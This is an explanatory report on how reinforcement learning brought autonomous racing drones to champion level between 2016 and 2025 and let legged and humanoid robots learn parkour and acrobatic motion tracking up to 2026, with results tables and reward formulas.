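The clearest dated forecast, which turned out to be about right, came from Ryan Gury, chief technology officer of the Drone Racing League, a professional league for human pilots. In October 2019 he projected that autonomous drones would beat the world's best pilots in 2023, according to Tech Brew's *Drone Racing League Launches AI Competition* (2019). Adams reported that the league still predicted 2023 in December 2019, just after a human had easily beaten the best autonomous drone.

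Other people close to the sport gave no date. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory wrote in *Drone Race* (2017) that AI "could soon match" professional pilots. The league's founder, Nicholas Horbaczewski, said in Pressman's *A.I. Piloted Drones Are Going Pro, But Can’t Beat the Humans Yet* (2019) that no drone could yet fly a complex course as well as a person. *AlphaPilot* (2020), a leading team's account of the 2019 contest, called autonomous drones "still far from human performance". The last two statements described the technology at the time and did not predict how long the gap would last.

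### Half as fast as a human in 2019

The first autonomous drone race took place at a robotics conference in 2016. The winning team's drone passed 10 of the 26 gates in 86 seconds, according to the survey *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023). *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that top speeds in this annual series rose from 0.6 metres per second in 2016 to only 2.5 in 2019.

Drones did much better at their developers' own sites than in contests. In October 2017 engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory raced three of their drones against Ken Loo, a world-class pilot, in one of the laboratory's warehouses. Loo averaged 11.1 seconds a lap and the drones 13.9, only 25% longer. In *The Artificial Intelligence behind the winning entry*, De Wagter, Sheth and colleagues (2021) explain why contest results were so much worse. Teams had little time to adapt their software to an unfamiliar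 hall, the gates were slightly off their mapped positions, and the organisers had chosen the lighting for the audience.

The AlphaPilot contest of 2019 had all these difficulties. The Drone Racing League and the defence company Lockheed Martin offered $1 million to the best team, plus $250,000 if its drone could beat a human. Of the 424 teams that registered, nine reached the races. They all used the same 3-kilogram drone, built by the league, and could rarely test it. De Wagter and colleagues, who formed the MAVLab team from Delft University of Technology, tuned their software on 60 remote test flights of 5 to 15 seconds each. Their drone passed no gates in the first race because they had trained its vision in ordinary light and the show lighting overexposed the gates.

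By the final in December they had improved enough to win, with their drone covering 74 metres in 12 seconds at a top speed of 9.2 metres per second. It then raced Gabriel Kocher, one of the league's best pilots. The drone crashed into the first gate in one heat and took 12 seconds again in the other two, compared with 6 seconds for Kocher.

MAVLab used a neural network to find the gates in the camera images and a hand-designed controller to fly the drone. The controller slowed down when the drone was uncertain of its position and sped up once it was lined up with a gate. The team considered reinforcement learning but ruled it out. The organisers' simulator was ready only a few weeks before the first race, it delayed images by up to half a second, and the team had too little real flight time to find its other errors. Hwangbo and colleagues published their walking policy for ANYmal the same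 year, so reinforcement learning already worked on a real robot when researchers had the robot to themselves.

### Swift

Two and a half years later, a drone called Swift beat three champions. Kaufmann and colleagues, from the University of Zurich and Intel, gave it a perception system that estimates the drone's position and a policy that controls its flight.

The perception system starts with visual-inertial odometry, in which a camera unit tracks distinctive points between images and combines their apparent movement with measurements of acceleration and rotation to calculate how far the drone has moved. Small errors add up, so the estimate drifts, especially when images blur. To correct the drift, a neural network finds the corners of any gate in view. Swift has a map of the course and knows the size of the gates, so it can calculate the drone's position from where the corners appear in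 the image.

Gate sightings are noisy too, so Swift doesn't simply replace one estimate with the other. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, to keep a running estimate of the drift:

new drift = old drift + *K* · (measured drift − old drift)

The gain *K* is close to 1 when the gate sighting is precise and close to 0 when it is poor. Suppose the drone is 12.0 metres along the course according to the odometry and 11.5 metres according to a gate sighting, so the measured drift is 0.5 metres. If the filter's previous estimate of the drift was 0.3 metres and *K* = 0.5, the new estimate is 0.4 metres and the corrected position is 11.6 metres. The real filter does this in three dimensions and also tracks how fast the drift is growing.

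The policy is a small neural network with two layers of 128 units. Its input is 31 numbers: 15 for the drone's position, velocity and orientation, 12 for the positions of the next gate's four corners relative to the drone, and 4 for the previous action. Its output is the same four commands that a human pilot gives. Kaufmann and colleagues trained it in a simulator with proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm behind most of the walking policies, using the reward

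*r* = λ₁(*d*ₜ₋₁ − *d*ₜ) + *r*_camera + *r*_smooth − *r*_crash

Here *d*ₜ is the distance to the centre of the next gate at time step *t*, so the first term rewards getting closer. The total reward for reaching a given gate is the same at any speed, but each practice flight lasts at most 1,500 steps, so a faster drone earns more by passing more gates. The second term rewards pointing the camera at the next gate, since seeing gates improves the position estimate. The third discourages jerky commands, and the last subtracts 5 points for a crash, which also ends the flight. Training took 100 million steps and 50 minutes on one workstation.

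A policy trained this way flew badly on the real drone because the simulator misrepresented how the drone responds to commands and how inaccurate its position estimates are. Researchers working on walking robots mostly dealt with such errors through domain randomisation. Kaufmann and colleagues instead measured the errors by flying the drone round the real course for about 50 seconds while a motion-capture system, which uses fixed cameras to track markers on the drone, recorded its true position.

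The team compared the recording with the drone's own estimates to find how perception failed at each point of the course. These errors were partly random, so the team fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can generate any number of realistic error patterns. The errors in the simulated physics were mostly repeatable, so the simulator looked up the five most similar moments in the flight data and added the average acceleration that its own equations had missed. The team then trained the policy for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator. A second round of measurement and training changed lap times by only about 0.02 seconds.

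Kaufmann and colleagues tested this correction in simulation by comparing Swift with an uncorrected policy, a policy trained with domain randomisation, and a conventional controller following the fastest possible path. All four completed the course under ideal conditions, and the conventional controller was quickest. With either realistic aerodynamics or realistic perception errors, only Swift completed a lap without crashing. The comparison favours Swift, because the others had no real flight data. When the team gave them the same model of perception errors, they got further round the course, but Swift was still the only one to finish reliably.

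### The races of June 2022

The races took place in a hangar near Zurich in June 2022, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*. An outside professional pilot designed the course, which had seven gates and a 75-metre lap. Each race lasted three laps, and the human pilots had a week to practise on the course. Their drones matched Swift's in weight, shape and motors, and carried ballast in place of its computer. During the races Swift used only its onboard sensors.

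| Opponent | Title | Swift's wins | Swift's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 5 | 4 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | Two-time MultiGP world cup winner | 4 | 3 |
| Marvin Schaepper | Three-time Swiss champion | 6 | 3 |

Swift won 15 of 25 races. It lost four by colliding with its opponent, four by hitting a gate and only two by being slower. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human race, flown by Vanover. Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025), in *On Your Own*, calculated from the published recordings that Swift's best single lap took 5.11 seconds and the best human lap 5.19.

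These results show that Swift was about as good as the champions. They don't establish that it was better, because an equally good racer would win at least 15 of 25 races about 21% of the time. Kaufmann and colleagues themselves claimed "champion-level" performance.

Swift gained time in tight turns and at the start, where it took off 120 milliseconds sooner than the human pilots on average. In the split-S, a half-loop down through one gate and back through another directly below it, the humans were faster going in and coming out but slower overall. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift optimises over a longer stretch of the course, while human pilots plan about one gate ahead.

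Swift also had some physical advantages. Its reaction time was 40 milliseconds, against 220 for the pilots, and it could measure its own acceleration, which a pilot standing on the ground can't feel. The pilots had a faster camera, with 120 images per second to Swift's 30. They could also adjust their tactics, for example by slowing down to avoid risks when they had a clear lead. Swift did not take its opponent into account and flew the same way whether it was winning or losing.

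### Reinforcement learning against optimal control

That month, the same three pilots also raced another drone from the same laboratory. Song, Romero and colleagues used it in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) to study why reinforcement learning had overtaken optimal control. Optimal control was the established approach, in which a computer plans a movement with an explicit model of the drone and then corrects for deviations.

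They compared three controllers. The first, trajectory tracking, plans the fastest possible flight in advance, which takes hours of computation, and then minimises the difference between where the drone is and where the plan says it should be at each moment:

cost = Σ (state − planned state)² + (command − planned command)²

with weights on the different quantities. The second, contouring control, follows a planned path but adjusts the timing as it goes. The third is a policy trained by reinforcement learning, with no path at all. Like Swift's, its reward is the distance gained towards the next gate, with small deductions for fast rotation and large ones for crashes.

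| Average lap time (success rate) | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s (44%) | 5.03 s (76%) | 5.14 s (100%) |
| Realistic simulator | none finished (0%) | 5.34 s (20%) | 5.26 s (100%) |
| Real drone | none finished (0%) | 5.54 s (50%) | 5.35 s (85%) |

Planning was fastest when its model of the drone was nearly right, but it failed as conditions became more realistic. Earlier researchers had made both planning methods reliable on real drones by keeping some thrust in reserve or tuning cautiously, but their laps took 6.12 and 5.8 seconds.

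The policy's advantage came from its training objective rather than from reinforcement learning being better at finding solutions. Song and colleagues tested this by training two policies with the same algorithm. The first learned to follow the planned trajectory, using the same cost function as the conventional controller. It followed the plan less accurately than that controller did, and both failed in the realistic simulator. The second was trained on progress through the gates, without domain randomisation, and passed every gate in the realistic simulator.

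The fastest possible plan uses all the available thrust all the time, leaving none to correct errors. If a weak battery puts the drone slightly behind schedule, the controller steers toward a point further along the plan and may cut a corner into a gate. A policy rewarded for progress has no schedule to follow, so it steers the drone to the gate from wherever it is, in a way that worked in training. Optimal control can't easily use the same objective, because its solvers need smoother problems than "get through the gates quickly without touching them".

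The policy beat all three champions in time trials after only ten minutes of training, while the pilots had again had a week of practice. However, a motion-capture system gave the policy its position throughout, and the pilots had only their video. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the position data let the policy fly closer to the gates. These trials showed better-than-human control of a drone whose position is known almost perfectly. Swift's races were the fairer test, and its margin was much smaller.

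### Racing without external sensors

Swift needed motion capture for its 50 seconds of calibration, and most places where a drone might fly can't provide that. Bosello and colleagues, mostly at the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, built a drone that doesn't need it. It used a camera unit like Swift's and corrected drift in a similar way, from sightings of the gates. But it followed a planned trajectory using model predictive control, a form of optimal control that re-plans the next moments of flight many times a second.

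They tested it against Minchan Kim, a winner of several world titles. In an arena with motion capture, which the drone did not use in these flights, it averaged 4.65 seconds a lap and Kim averaged 4.71. This lead means little, because the drone flew only six laps, and without one 15.75-second lap among his 196, Kim would have averaged about 4.65 as well. His best lap was more than half a second faster than the drone's. In a hangar without motion capture, on a copy of Swift's course, Kim was faster on average, at 5.80 seconds to the drone's 6.02. The drone was far more consistent, with a standard deviation in lap times of 0.06 seconds to Kim's 0.40.

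Kaufmann and colleagues had written that no traditional method had matched Swift or the champions, even with motion capture. Bosello and colleagues came within 4% of a world champion using a traditional method without motion capture, so the advantage of reinforcement learning is smaller than the 2023 results suggested. But their work also supports Song and colleagues' explanation. Their drone could produce thrust of about seven times its weight, but they planned trajectories as if it could produce only 3.8 times, to leave room for errors.

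The strongest evidence comes from a contest in Abu Dhabi on 11 and 12 April 2025, because the teams did not control the conditions. The organisers supplied the drones, set out 11 gates in a large hall, and banned external tracking and precise measurement of the course. Each drone had a single camera, whereas Swift had used a stereo pair. The camera had a cheap rolling shutter, which records an image line by line and so distorts it during fast movement.

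MAVLab won again, with a system called MonoRace. A neural network marks the gates in each image, and the software calculates the drone's position from their corners and combines it with the motion sensors' readings. The policy, which has three layers of 64 units, sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second, skipping the conventional flight controller that Swift's commands went through. Bahnam and colleagues trained it entirely in simulation with domain randomisation, varying most of the drone's physical properties by 40% or 50% for most versions.

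Without motion capture to reveal errors in the position estimates, the team used each estimate to calculate where the gates should appear in the camera image and compared that with where the network had found them. If the two did not overlap well, the software adjusted its parameters, usually the assumed camera angle, because the camera shifted after every knock. Vibration and hard turns also pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 times gravity, and the false readings caused several crashes. The team fixed this by using accelerations predicted by a model of the drone whenever the sensor disagreed too strongly with the model.

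MonoRace won the main time trial for autonomous drones and then knocked out three human world champions in head-to-head races. It reached 28.2 metres per second (just over 100 kilometres per hour). It completed the two laps in 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 seconds in the semi-final. The fastest recorded human time in the knockout rounds was 19.14 seconds.

The speed advantage is therefore clear, at least on that course, but the individual races were less close than they sound. The organisers recorded no finishing time for any of MonoRace's three human opponents, presumably because they crashed or dropped out, and none for MonoRace itself in the final. Reliability was also a problem for the autonomous drones. The version that won the time trial completed five of its seven flights, and at least two other autonomous drones lost to humans in the quarter-finals without recording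 a time.

| | Position data while racing | Measure | Drone | Human | Drone ÷ human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet Propulsion Laboratory, 2017 | onboard | average lap | 13.9 s | 11.1 s | 1.25 |
| AlphaPilot final, 2019 | onboard | one run | 12 s | 6 s | 2.0 |
| Swift, 2022 | onboard | best lap | 5.11 s | 5.19 s | 0.98 |
| Bosello and colleagues, hangar, 2025 | onboard | average lap | 6.02 s | 5.80 s | 1.04 |
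| MonoRace, 2025 | onboard | best time in knockout rounds | 16.59 s | 19.14 s | 0.87 |

The ratios don't form a smooth trend because the test conditions differ. Drones looked worse in 2019 than in 2017 mainly because AlphaPilot was a harder test. The 2019 and 2025 results are the most informative to compare, since both came from externally run contests on unfamiliar courses and the same university team won both. Its drone went from taking twice as long as a leading human to taking 13% less time. Some of the increase in absolute speed came from better hardware. The AlphaPilot drone's thrust was 1.4 times its weight, compared with 4.1 times for Swift.

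News reports in October 2026 covered an autonomous drone's victory over three former world champions in Abu Dhabi in 2025. DeGeurin (2026) described the victory in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, and Adrien's *À 100 km/h, un drone FPV autonome bat des champions humains* (2026) confirms the date. A separate American contest, apparently held in autumn 2026, had no human pilots. Every team used the same single-camera drone without GPS, as Brejlová describes in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*.

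### Known courses, changed light and traffic

When Swift's results appeared in 2023, Guido de Croon of the Delft team said that to beat people in any racing environment, a drone would still need to cope with wind, changing light, less clearly defined gates, other drones and "many other factors" (Brumfiel, 2023). By 2026 researchers had dealt with only some of these.

The most progress has been in handling changes in light. Swift's perception could fail if the course looked different from its training data. Bosello and colleagues flew at all hours in a hangar with sunlight through the windows. They also took their drone to an outdoor course at the 2024 Abu Dhabi Grand Prix, where it beat a professional pilot, though one less skilled than Kim. MonoRace's vision network trained on seven times as many synthetic images as real ones, with randomly varied colours and backgrounds, to make it less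 dependent on a particular hall.

All these drones were still prepared for a specific course, with a map of its gates and either a trajectory planned for it or a policy trained on it, so none has raced a champion on an unfamiliar course. For each new venue, Bosello and colleagues needed a new trajectory and about 80 labelled images. Errors in the map are tolerable at low speed. In simulation, MAVLab's 2019 drone could still finish when gates were 3 metres from their mapped positions, but it flew at only about 5 metres per second, which left time to correct its path. MonoRace also needs rectangular gates, whereas a human can fly through other shapes without any training.

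Flying near other drones remains a serious weakness for autonomous racers. Collisions with opponents caused four of Swift's ten losses, and a bump that a human pilot could recover from made it crash. Bosello and colleagues' drone crashed four times in the hangar, three of them in collisions with the drone flown by Kim, who kept flying after two of those collisions. In Abu Dhabi, MonoRace, which could not detect other aircraft, flew into another drone during a race between four autonomous drones and finished third.

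Training a single network to turn camera images into motor commands might remove the dependence on maps and gate corners. Bahnam and colleagues reported that such end-to-end systems were promising but had not yet matched the best designs with separate perception and control. They also expected these systems to help with a limitation of MonoRace, whose policy treats its position estimate as exact and so can't learn to fly more carefully when the estimate is poor.

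### Scoring the 2023 forecast

Gury's forecast named only a year, so the middle of 2023 is a reasonable date to score against. Swift beat the champions in June 2022, about a year earlier than forecast. Most people learned of the races when Kaufmann and colleagues published them on 30 August 2023, and if that date is used instead, the forecast was right to the year. If beating the best pilots requires an independently organised contest with no motion capture at any stage, the capability arrived in April 2025, 1.8 years later than forecast. If it also requires unseen courses and heavy traffic, the arrival will be later still, because no drone has met that standard.

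So drone racing did not clearly arrive early. Gury had a commercial reason to be optimistic, since his league was promoting a contest between humans and machines. He also gave no probability, so it is impossible to say how much any particular date should have surprised him. But he made his forecast when the best autonomous drones could barely complete a course, and he was off by at most two years for any version of the feat that a drone has achieved.

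The 2017 warehouse race, in which drones came within 25% of a world-class pilot, suggested that human champions would lose their lead much sooner than the annual conference races implied. Top speeds at the conference races rose by about 2 metres per second in three years, so someone looking only at those might have expected humans to stay ahead for decades. People surprised by Swift in 2023 had probably followed only the conference races, or neither contest.

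## 2021 to 2026: parkour, acrobatics and whole-body motion

In November 2017 Boston Dynamics released a video of its humanoid robot Atlas doing a backflip, and in 2021 a video of two Atlas robots running and vaulting through an obstacle course. Engineers had built these movements by hand with detailed physical models. Zhuang, Fu and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Robot Parkour Learning* that the enormous effort this took and the price of the hardware kept other groups from reproducing such feats. Cheng, Shi and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Extreme Parkour with Legged Robots* that traditional methods could do parkour only if the position, size and type of every obstacle had been measured beforehand.

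Reinforcement learning was far behind at first. More than a year after the backflip, Hwangbo and colleagues published a learned policy for walking on a flat floor, and the mountain hike that followed was still at walking pace. The same method has since produced jumps, climbs, cartwheels and flips. This was difficult because random trial and error hardly ever finds such movements, and because a single policy had to select among them without help.

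### Parkour on four legs

A small robot facing a box taller than its legs gets nothing for almost climbing it, so ordinary reinforcement learning tends to leave it stuck in front of the box. Zhuang and colleagues solved this by making the simulated obstacles penetrable at first. The robot could push its body through a box, but it paid a penalty at every time step:

penalty = *v* · Σ (α + β · *d*(*p*))

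The sum runs over the checkpoints *p* on the robot's body that are inside the obstacle, *d*(*p*) is how deep each one is, *v* is the forward speed, and α and β are constants. Without the factor *v*, the robot could reduce its total penalty by moving through the obstacle faster. The obstacles got higher or wider as the robot learned to avoid them, and in a second stage they became solid. In simulation, policies trained this way climbed successfully in 95% of trials and leapt across gaps in 82%. Policies that faced solid obstacles from the start never succeeded at climbing or leaping.

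Zhuang and colleagues trained five specialist policies, for climbing, leaping, crawling, running and tilting sideways through narrow slits. Each specialist received the exact dimensions of the obstacle. They then used teacher-student training to merge the five into one policy that relied on a depth camera, which measures the distance at each pixel. The merged policy needed a memory because, once the robot's front legs are on a box, the edge that its hind legs have to clear is out of the camera's view. A real Unitree A1 running the policy climbed 0.40 metres and crossed gaps of 0.60 metres, succeeding in eight of ten trials at each task. The robot also backed away for another run-up after a failed climb, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

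Cheng and colleagues went further with the same model of robot, and did without specialists. Their main reward was

*r* = min(**v** · **d**, *v*_cmd)

where **v** is the robot's velocity, **d** is an arrow of length 1 pointing to the next waypoint, and *v*_cmd is the desired speed. The product **v** · **d** counts only movement towards the waypoint, so a robot running at 1 metre per second but 45 degrees off course earns 0.71. They also penalised footsteps within 5 centimetres of an edge. Without this penalty the policy saved energy by stepping as close to edges as possible, and the real robot sometimes missed them.

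During training, the waypoints supplied the direction, but the final policy had to work it out from the camera image, because an error of a few degrees can ruin a long jump. It chose directions better than a trained person steering with a joystick. The robot jumped onto a 0.5-metre box, about twice its hip height, and across a 0.8-metre gap, about twice the distance between its front and hind feet. It also walked on its front legs, even down stairs. Training took less than 20 hours on one consumer graphics card. The real-world tests had only five trials per setting, so the success rates are rough estimates.

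In *ANYmal Parkour*, Hoeller, Rudin and colleagues (2023) used the much larger ANYmal D, which weighs about 55 kilograms, and trained separate policies for walking, jumping, climbing up, climbing down and crouching. A perception network reconstructed the surroundings in three dimensions from depth cameras and a laser scanner, filling in hidden parts such as the top of a tall box. A navigation policy then chose a skill and a target for it. If a box was too high to climb directly, the robot took a detour over a lower one. In 1,000 runs on each of three courses, the navigation policy succeeded 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 61% to 95% for a sequence of skills and targets that the researchers had fixed by hand.

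| | Robot | Highest obstacle | Widest gap | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues, 2023 | Unitree A1 | 0.40 m | 0.60 m | 80% success in ten real trials each |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2023 | Unitree A1 | 0.50 m | 0.80 m | Real robot, five trials per setting |
| Hoeller and colleagues, 2023 | ANYmal D | 1 m | 1 m | Largest sizes in training; success drops sharply near them |

Hoeller and colleagues warned that their system used eight neural networks, some of which had to be retrained whenever another changed. The system was also limited to a few kinds of obstacle, and they did not know how well it would work in a place like a collapsed building.

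Two years later, Rudin, He and colleagues (2025) at the same laboratory published a partial answer in *Parkour in the wild*. They trained nine specialist policies and merged them into one that used depth cameras. Merging lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points on average, because the merged policy could not always identify which specialist to copy. A thin wall, for example, can look just like a box until the robot starts to climb. The team therefore trained the merged policy further with ordinary reinforcement learning on a wider range of terrain, including 3D scans of rubble from rescue training sites. Success on simulated rubble not used in training rose from 15% to 95%. The policy also learned to stop further from a box and tilt the robot's body so that the cameras could see the top.

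Rudin and colleagues then took the real robot to rescue training sites, where it crossed loose rocks, mud and collapsed structures. But the policy did not combine its skills reliably. In simulation it succeeded about 99% of the time at climbing down from platforms and at crossing stepping stones, but only 54% of the time at climbing down onto stepping stones. Once this gap was found, further training with 3% of the practice on this terrain raised success to 92% and barely affected the other skills.

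Obstacle-crossing robots usually moved at about 1 metre per second, according to Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) in *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*. To make their robot, HOUND, go faster, they used a simplified two-dimensional model to compute 180,000 example movements, 15.5 hours' worth, in eight minutes. They trained a network on these movements to produce joint torques for trotting and bounding, then used reinforcement learning to train a policy for when and how to use each gait. HOUND reached 4.25 metres per second while clearing a 60-centimetre step. It also completed a 1.1-kilometre route through a campus with stairs and ramps, using only onboard sensors.

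HOUND reached its highest speed, 6 metres per second, just before landing from a jump down three 30-centimetre steps. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a 90-centimetre fall alone produces a speed of 4.2 metres per second.

### Copying a human movement

Humanoids can learn parkour from rewards alone. In *Humanoid Parkour Learning*, Zhuang, Yao and Zhao (2024) trained one to jump onto a 0.42-metre platform, leap a 0.8-metre gap and run at 1.8 metres per second. But policies trained this way tend to use mainly the legs, and a formula that rewards a cartwheel or a dance is hard to write. Most recent work on humanoids therefore uses motion tracking, in which the policy is given a recorded movement to copy.

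The recording can come from a motion-capture studio or from ordinary video. A person and a robot have different proportions and joints, so the next step is retargeting, which converts each frame of the recording into a pose the robot can adopt. Marew, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Motion Retargeting Pipeline for Scalable Humanoid Robot Learning*, first scale the recording to the robot's size and then find the pose *q* that minimises

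*J*(*q*) = ½ Σ *w*ₛ ‖*p*ₛ(*q*) − *p*ₛ\*‖² + ½ *w*₁ ‖*q* − *q*_normal‖² + ½ *w*₂ ‖*q* − *q*_previous‖²

Here *p*ₛ(*q*) is the position of a body part such as a hand or foot, *p*ₛ\* is its position in the recording, and the *w*'s are weights. The first term matches the person's pose. The second, which covers only the joints, keeps them near a normal posture when several poses would fit equally well. The third prevents jumps between frames. The solution must also stay within the robot's joint limits and keep the robot's limbs from passing through each other or the floor.

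Many retargeting programs don't enforce all these limits. Li, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrack*, found that parts of the robot sank into the floor in 68% of one large retargeted collection and floated above it in 3%. Even if a pose avoids both problems, the movement it belongs to may require impossible forces. A policy can't both follow such a movement accurately and stay upright. Li and colleagues first trained a policy with full access to the simulator's information to imitate the flawed recordings. They then used the simulated robot's movements as the new recordings, because the simulator ensured that these were physically possible.

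The tracking reward compares the robot with the recording at every time step. A typical version, from Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026), in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, is

*r* = Σ *w*ᵢ · exp(−*e*ᵢ/σᵢ²) − penalties

Each *e*ᵢ is a squared error in a quantity such as the robot's overall position, the positions and speeds of its body parts, or its joint angles. The penalties cover sliding feet, hard landings, jerky commands and joints near their limits. For the positions of body parts, σ is 0.3 metres. If every part is 10 centimetres off, this term is 0.89 of its maximum, falling to 0.37 at 30 centimetres and 0.02 at 60.

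That steep drop causes trouble early in training, because a robot that has never landed a jump loses less by staying on the ground than by trying and falling. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, used two standard remedies. They ended an attempt once the robot strayed too far from the recording, a technique called early termination. The limit started at 1.5 metres, so that the robot could learn to balance, and gradually tightened to 0.3 metres. They also started each attempt at a random point in the movement, so that the robot could practise landing before it had learned to take off.

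A policy trained like this runs on the real robot, but roughly. Gao and colleagues recorded the robot's attempts with motion capture and replayed the same commands in the simulator, where the simulated robot moved differently. They then trained a second network, π, to adjust the commands so that the simulator reproduced what had really happened:

next state = *f*(*s*, *a* + π(*s*, *a*))

where *f* is the simulator, *s* the robot's state and *a* the policy's command. If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, for instance, π learns to weaken the leg commands. Gao and colleagues continued training the policy in this corrected simulator and then removed π before running the policy on the robot. The idea resembles the correction that Kaufmann and colleagues used for their racing drone, and it also depends on motion capture during calibration but not afterwards.

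With this method a Unitree G1 humanoid jumped 1.5 metres forward and copied the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo's celebration, a jump with a half-turn in the air. Gao and colleagues reported lower tracking errors than with domain randomisation or with two other ways of correcting the simulator. But the policy's only information about its goal was a number that rose from 0 at the start of the movement to 1 at the end, so it could perform only a single short routine.

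### From one clip to a library of movements

Other systems made motion tracking more general. BeyondMimic (2025) trained accurate trackers and used a generative diffusion model to combine movements for tasks such as walking to a chosen point. Li and colleagues judged it excellent on single clips but not robust over long sequences. SONIC (2025) relied on scale instead. Marew and colleagues put its training data at over 100 million frames, or about 700 hours of human movement, compared with about 40 hours in AMASS, a standard public collection. They also measured the speed of retargeting, which adapts human movement to a robot's body. One existing program processed 67 frames per second and would take 17 days to convert that much data. Their own program, at 9,156 frames per second, would take three hours.

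Acrobatics does not require data on SONIC's scale. Li and colleagues used public data collections and one policy to keep a G1 performing varied movements, including flips and cartwheels, for an hour.

The many systems differed in so many ways that it was hard to tell which differences mattered. To find out, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman changed one thing at a time. They trained each version on 11,151 clips, which took about 25 hours on one consumer graphics card, and tested it in simulation on 1,024 others. Their standard policy placed body parts an average of 4.4 centimetres from their targets, while the robot as a whole drifted by 20 centimetres. No version fell in any test clip.

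| Change to the standard policy | Effect on tracking errors |
|---|---|
| Remove its memory of the last 10 time steps | 10% to 50% larger |
| Remove the recording's joint speeds from its input | 7% to 15% larger |
| Double its memory to 20 time steps | Mixed, from 7% smaller to 4% larger |
| Express commands relative to a fixed posture instead of the recording | Mixed, from 5% smaller to 6% larger |
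| Add teacher-student training | Mixed, from 8% smaller to 8% larger |

The last row is surprising because Lee and colleagues could not train a blind walking policy for rough ground without a teacher. A teacher probably adds little here because a recorded movement already guides the policy at every moment.

The ranking of complete systems depends on the measure. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman retrained TWIST2, a rival system, on the same clips as their own policy. TWIST2 placed body parts 10% more accurately but did 32% to 81% worse on every other measure. A comparison that reports a single error can therefore favour almost any design.

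Physical models are still useful alongside learning. In *HybridMimic* (Tay, Chang and Gu, 2026), the learned policy's commands pass through a simple physical model that calculates the forces needed at the feet. On a real Booster T1 humanoid, this reduced the error in the robot's position by 13% compared with a leading purely learned controller. Tay and colleagues still trained a separate policy for each movement.

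### Choosing movements by sight

A tracker that repeats a recorded climb onto a 50-centimetre box will fail at a much taller one. In *Learning Whole-Body Humanoid Locomotion via Motion Generation and Motion Tracking*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026) paired a tracker with a generator, a diffusion model that uses a map of the terrain to propose the next half-second of movement. They started with only about five minutes of recorded human movement and expanded it to an hour by varying the obstacles and adjusting the movements to fit. To measure how badly the tracker does without the generator, they compared the full system in simulation with the same tracker following one fixed recording.

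| Success in simulation | Fixed recording | With generator |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cm box (as recorded) | 99.8% | 100% |
| 70 cm box | 60.6% | 96.6% |
| 80 cm box | 23.0% | 96.2% |
| 20 cm stairs (as recorded) | 98.0% | 100% |
| 25 cm stairs | 11.4% | 98.6% |

Adding five centimetres to each stair made the fixed recording fail almost completely. The real G1, which is about 1.3 metres tall, climbed a 75-centimetre box using its hands and knees, and sometimes walked round a box when the robot was badly placed to climb it. The system depends on a map made with a laser scanner and performs substantially worse when the map is poor.

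Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Generate, Track, Improve*, avoided the map by giving the generator and the tracker images from depth cameras. They also trained the generator on its own results in simulation, which raised the rate of successful crossings by up to 25 percentage points. With one pair of policies, a G1 walked, ran, jumped on and off boxes, and climbed a real 15-step staircase. They noted that SONIC's generator was built for flat ground and receives no information about the terrain.

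Atlas could do a backflip before these learned systems appeared. With learning, one training program can now cover thousands of movements, a small team can run it in a day or two, and the robot can fit its movements to obstacles that nobody has measured.

As with learned walking, there is no median forecast for any of this, so we can't say whether it came early. The arrival date would also depend on which feat was being forecast. A humanoid did a backflip in 2017, cheap four-legged robots chose their own way over obstacles in 2023, and humanoids did so from 2024.

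### Motors and prices

Some of the progress came from better and cheaper robots. The 2017 Atlas was hydraulic, and Boston Dynamics replaced it with an electric model only in April 2024. Most robots in the studies above have electric motors, many with low gearing.

Gears multiply a motor's torque, but they also make the joint harder to push from outside. If a motor turns *N* times for each turn of the joint, its inertia is multiplied by *N*² at the joint. That is a factor of 10,000 with 100:1 gearing but only 100 with 10:1. A low-geared joint is backdrivable, so a force on the foot can turn the motor backwards. The leg then gives way a little on landing instead of passing the whole shock to the gears. Such joints are also easier to simulate, because the torque at the joint follows closely from the current in the motor. However, they need a powerful motor. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's settings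 imply a maximum knee torque of about 139 newton-metres for the G1, which weighs around 35 kilograms, while the joints of the 55-kilogram ANYmal D produce 85.

How the policy uses the motors also matters. When Amadio and Mingo Hoffman made the G1's joints stiffer, as several other systems do, the average torque during a crouch hardly changed, but peak torque rose from 54.5 to 75.2 newton-metres and the ankles wobbled more. Leg shape is another limit. *Pretraining-finetuning Framework for Efficient Co-design* (2024) describes a method that optimises a four-legged robot's leg lengths together with its policy, and reports a long jump of 1.0 metre, compared with Cheng and colleagues' 0.8.

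Legged robots became much cheaper. Boston Dynamics began selling its four-legged Spot in June 2020 for $74,500. The Chinese company Unitree launched the four-legged Go1 in 2021 from $2,700, the G1 humanoid in May 2024 from $16,000, and a smaller humanoid, the R1, in July 2025 from $5,900. These are starting prices, and the versions that researchers can program cost much more. Even so, a university group could now afford to buy a humanoid and risk breaking it.

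The G1 has become the standard research humanoid. Gao, Li, Marew, Zhang, Olkin, Amadio and their colleagues all used it. Using the same robot makes it easy for groups to build on each other's code, but it also means that much of the evidence about humanoid agility comes from a single design.

### Falls, motion capture and objects

Most of the success rates come from simulation. For real robots, researchers more often report that a movement worked than how many attempts it took, so these studies don't show how often a G1 falls when it tries a flip. The few hardware measurements are small. For example, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman put their robot on a soft mattress, where it could crouch with both feet planted, but they thought it would need special training to walk there.

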